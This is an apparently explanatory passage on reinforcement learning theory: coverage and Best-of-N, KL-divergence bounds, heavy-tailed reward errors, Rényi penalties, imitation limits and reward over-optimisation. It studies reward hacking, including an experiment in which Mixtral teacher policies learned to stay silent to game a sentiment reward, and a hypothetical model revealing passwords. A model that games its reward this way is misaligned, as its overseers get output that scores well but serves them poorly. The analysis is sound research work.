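For example, suppose a good policy uses one solution 90% of the time and another 10%. The model gives them probabilities of 9% and 0.001%, so the ratios are 10 and 10,000. With N = 100, only the second solution's ratio exceeds N, so Cov_N is 10%. Chen and colleagues prove that with on the order of N samples, Best-of-N falls short of the good policy by an amount of order Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work well.

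The usual measure of pretraining quality, cross-entropy, tracks the average log-probability of text. Up to a constant, it equals the KL divergence from the training distribution to the model. That divergence does limit the coverage profile, since

Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e),

but the limit is weak for long responses. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens. With N = 1,000, the bound is then 1.7, which is vacuous because Cov_N is a probability.

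Actual coverage can be much better than this bound suggests. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task where they could compute both coverage and KL divergence. At the end of training, the divergence was proportional to sequence length, but the coverage profile did not depend on length. During training, the divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, better than the divergence did.

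A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore choose a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints that uses quantities a developer can estimate. On the graph task, the tournament selected models with better Pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

These experiments are stronger evidence about Best-of-N than about reinforcement learning. Pass@N depends almost directly on coverage, so a close relationship between the two is unsurprising. Chen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which a model's Best-of-N results strongly indicated its performance after reinforcement learning, but they say the role of coverage in methods such as GRPO is less well understood. The film-quotation experiments test that role more directly, because the researchers changed the starting probability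 themselves.

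## Does a limit on KL divergence bound the harm from a wrong reward?

Developers penalise or limit KL divergence from the reference policy partly to keep the trained policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. How well this works depends on how rare harmful responses are under the reference policy and how large the reward model's errors on those responses can be.

### Two bounds that hold for any policy

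Suppose the reference policy produces some kind of harmful response with probability p, the new policy produces it with probability q, and the divergence is at most k. Sorting all responses into just two groups, harmful and harmless, can only lower the divergence, so

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ k.

The terms q log q and (1 − q) log(1 − q) add up to at least −log 2, and −(1 − q) log(1 − p) is never negative. Therefore

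**q ≤ (k + log 2) / log(1/p)**

With p = 10⁻⁹ and k = 10 nats (units of divergence using natural logarithms), the bound is 10.69/20.72, or about 52%. A response that the reference gives once in a billion attempts could therefore make up about half of the new policy's output. The bound is nearly tight, because a policy that gives this response 52% of the time and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions has a divergence of almost exactly 10 nats.

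For small k the formula is too loose, but the first inequality shows that 0.15 nats is enough to raise the same response to a probability of 1%. A limit on the KL divergence averaged over prompts is weaker still. Making a one-in-a-billion response certain on 1% of prompts requires 20.7 nats on those prompts but adds only 0.21 nats to the average.

The divergence also doesn't depend on whether a response is good or bad. A policy that always solves a problem the reference solves once in a thousand attempts must have a divergence of at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Any limit that allows this also allows a policy that always gives a harmful response that was equally rare under the reference.

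The second bound concerns averages. No policy can score more than β log Z on the KL-regularised objective, as the Gibbs identity showed, so for every β

E_π[r] ≤ βk + β log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

A reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if its tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. More precisely, the last term must exceed the reference's average reward by at most σ²/(2β), and the same must hold for −r. The rise in average reward is then at most βk + σ²/(2β), which is smallest at β = σ/√(2k):

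**E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ σ√(2k)**

At k = 10 this bound is about 4.5σ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. If rewards are normally distributed, the Gibbs policy reaches it exactly. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so the bound is vacuous once k exceeds 2.

The same bound limits how far the *true* reward can fall, but σ can be far larger than the standard deviation. For example, if a harm of size 1 occurs once in a billion responses, its standard deviation is about 0.00003, but the smallest valid σ is 0.155, roughly 5,000 times larger. With the correct σ, the bound at k = 10 is 0.69, which is consistent with the 52% above. A developer who estimated σ from the spread of a few thousand samples would get zero.

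Two policies with the same divergence can also carry very different risks. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. But it can't make any response more than n times as likely, so the probability of the one-in-a-billion response stays below 0.006%, while an arbitrary policy with the same divergence can raise it to 52%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

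In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens when the second bound's assumption fails. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Their first theorem shows that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

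For example, suppose that under the reference policy, the chance that a reward exceeds x is 1/x³. A fine-tuned policy could raise the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴. This would add at least 100 to the average reward but only about 0.003 nats of KL divergence. By moving further into the tail, the policy could gain more reward with less divergence. If the chance were e^(−x) instead, raising the probability of rewards above a million to 10⁻⁴ would take about 100 nats. In the Gibbs formula, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite, so the regularised objective has no maximum.

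If V is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny divergence from the reference can barely change the average of V. The policies in the theorem are therefore about as useful as the reference, despite their very high learned reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, and distinguishes it from a strong form, in which over-optimising does harm. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training might instead find policies whose reward and divergence both keep growing.

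The theorem applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and an unrestricted policy can produce any distribution over texts. Strictly, a model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and no heavy tail. In practice, the problem can still arise if the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise cannot cause it.

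### Light tails help only if the error is independent

Kwa and colleagues prove a more favorable theorem for light-tailed errors. If the true utility V has no upper limit and the error X is independent of V, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. The Gibbs formula explains this when the averages involved are finite. The weight exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and if X is independent of V, exp(X/β) has the same average at every level of V. The policy's distribution of true utility is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect reward, although the error adds to the KL divergence.

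Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail if we assume only that the error averages zero at every level of V. In one of the paper's counterexamples, V is normally distributed, and the error is large when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. The highest learned rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for a high learned reward pushes V towards 1 and no further. The paper gives the limit as 0, but a higher V still raises the learned reward within that range. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

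To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Scores from a small Pythia-based model on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size are too small to show how one-in-a-million responses score, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The highest-scoring one they found was 1.9 above Llama's average, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A fine-tuned model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13.4 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.019. A stronger search might find worse cases.

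Given these results, heavy tails are unlikely to explain problems with those two reward models. Independence is much less plausible, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### A stricter divergence

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes large probability ratios more severely. They prove that a fixed Rényi limit bounds the learned reward even for many heavy-tailed distributions. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C^π from the previous section, so it is closely related to the chi-squared penalty described there. Because q ≤ √(pC^π), limiting this divergence to 10 keeps the probability of the one-in-a-billion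 response to at most 0.5%.

In their experiments, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The original scores looked light-tailed, so the researchers raised their magnitudes to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the scores in the same order but stretches the extremes. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score then rose and later collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, whereas with Rényi penalties it levelled off. The two kinds of penalty differed in the same way when a policy learned to exploit an unmodified reward model with token sequences that can be nonsense as text.

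All these runs used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than from the change of divergence.

### Close to an imitation is not close to the original

Both bounds measure distance from the reference policy, and a small distance is reassuring only if that policy is safe. A pretrained model imitates people imperfectly. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such a model without staying close to human behavior.

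Suppose a trusted person never reveals passwords, but a model trained to imitate that person reveals them 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitation is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so the model scores very well on the usual training measure. A policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Imitation training heavily penalises a model for missing things that people do, but hardly penalises it for sometimes doing things that they never would. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those behaviours, and raising the 1% to 100% requires a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitation.

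Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the person acts, with more weight on shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever maximises the reward. No past data can contradict it. If describing this switch took 15 extra bits, the hypothesis would keep at least 2⁻¹⁵ times the weight of the normal one, and a policy could follow it with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 10 nats. Real descriptions would be longer and the divergence larger, but the total would not grow with how long the policy then acts. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

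No language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a teacher, and its reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. They built a KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy. The trained teachers learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came early, as the policies established the silence, and continuing it added very little. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than that of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time, and better than that of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time.

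In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token therefore does not show that a policy is safe. Cohen and colleagues also argue, without measuring it, that real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence in fewer than one conversation in 22,000 (e¹⁰), so the policy was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour. The silence was also a mild failure, and they discarded one 10-nat run because it had not learned to earn much reward.

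The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, any policy within k of this imitator is also within k of the trusted person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model.

### Can a wrong reward be safe to optimise?

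Developers would not need to limit divergence if raising a policy's learned reward could never lower its true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards *unhackable* on a set of policies if the rewards never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders, though either reward may rate two policies equally.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the learned reward omits the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, the two rewards are unhackable, because every room included in the learned reward is worth as much as the omitted one. They become hackable if the robot can clean a room only some of the time. Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, 90% of the time, then raises the average learned reward from 0 to 0.9 but lowers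 the average true reward from 1 to 0.9.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. For responses to one prompt, expected reward is a sum of the response probabilities, weighted by the rewards. Unless one reward is constant or the two sets of weights agree up to an added constant and a positive scale, some small change in the probabilities raises one sum and lowers the other.

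The theorem applies to any set of policies that has volume in the space of all policies. This includes the set of nearly optimal policies, the set of nearly deterministic policies, and the set of policies within any positive KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every response a nonzero probability. A KL limit can reduce the harm, but it cannot make the learned reward's ranking of policies reliable.

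When the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward that isn't constant can only rank the policies in one order or its reverse.

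The policies a neural network can represent take up zero volume in the space of all policies, because 10¹² parameters cannot set 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ probabilities independently. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't apply to them directly, and a very restricted class of policies can protect against a wrong reward. Suppose the policy in the first section's yes-or-no example must answer "yes" with the same probability p on both prompts, and the learned reward for "no" on prompt B is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The average learned reward is 0.2 + 0.3p and the average true reward is 0.3 + 0.2p. Both rise with p, so training that increases the learned reward also increases the true one. If the policy can use a different probability for each prompt, the same error makes the rewards hackable.

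This protection disappears as parameters are added. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two objectives rank some pair of policies oppositely whenever a small step can raise one objective and lower the other. The same reasoning applies to steps in a network's parameters. If the network has one parameter, no such step exists when both objectives slope the same way, but with billions of parameters, ruling out such a step requires the two gradients to point in exactly the same direction everywhere. The set of policies is finite because computers store parameters with finite precision, but the theorem for finite sets only shows that some unhackable partner exists, and gives no reason to expect the learned reward to be that partner.

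A guarantee for a few policies is more realistic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for only two policies, the reference and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. The optimal policy therefore can't appear to improve on the reference while actually being worse. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training produces before it reaches the optimum.

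### Measured over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic measurements in 2022. They treated one reward model as the true or "gold" reward and trained smaller proxy models to predict it. According to Mroueh, the proxy reward rose in proportion to √k, where k is the KL divergence, for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the fitted gold curve was a√k − bk, which returns to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks.

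The rise in proxy reward matches the sub-Gaussian bound. The fall in gold reward does not follow from either bound, and independent light-tailed errors cannot produce it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility are related, because the features that raise the proxy's errors are ones people dislike.

A small example shows how this produces the same curve. For ordinary responses, the proxy and true rewards are equal and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One response in a million is nonsense, with a proxy reward of 8 but a true reward of −5. The table gives the exact Gibbs policies.

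| β | KL from reference | Proxy reward | True reward | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| 0.67 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 5.3 | −1.8 | 55% |
| 0.33 | 13.8 | 8.0 | −5.0 | 99.7% |

The tails are light, and the proxy is exactly right 99.9999% of the time under the reference policy. The second bound still guarantees a true gain of at least the proxy gain minus σ√(2k), where σ now describes the proxy's error. But σ is about 2.5 here, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful in any row. If a developer used the error's standard deviation of 0.013 instead, the formula would give a minimum gain of 5.2 at β = 0.5, where the true reward falls by 1.8.

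Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way at higher divergences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the gold curve and its peak must both depend on the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy. A developer should therefore choose the KL limit k with that number in mind, since no single value is safe for all reward models.

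Newer measurements are not always easy to place on the old curve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold reward against recorded KL divergences, some of which are negative. A true KL divergence cannot be negative, so the paper does not treat these values as raw measurements or fit a scaling law to them.

Some recent methods try to keep the reward accurate instead of keeping the policy close to the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much the policy can learn. It instead penalises large policy gradients, to steer training towards regions where the proxy reward is more accurate. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n selects, while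 still fitting the human comparisons. On a summarisation task, this raised the rate at which best-of-n summaries beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

Xu and colleagues then trained a policy against the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. It moved far from the data and still performed well, so a large divergence is not harmful in itself. Their theoretical guarantee depends on coverage rather than on divergence. It compares their best-of-n policy with the best-of-n policy for any other reward, provided that the dataset covers the responses the other policy would choose.
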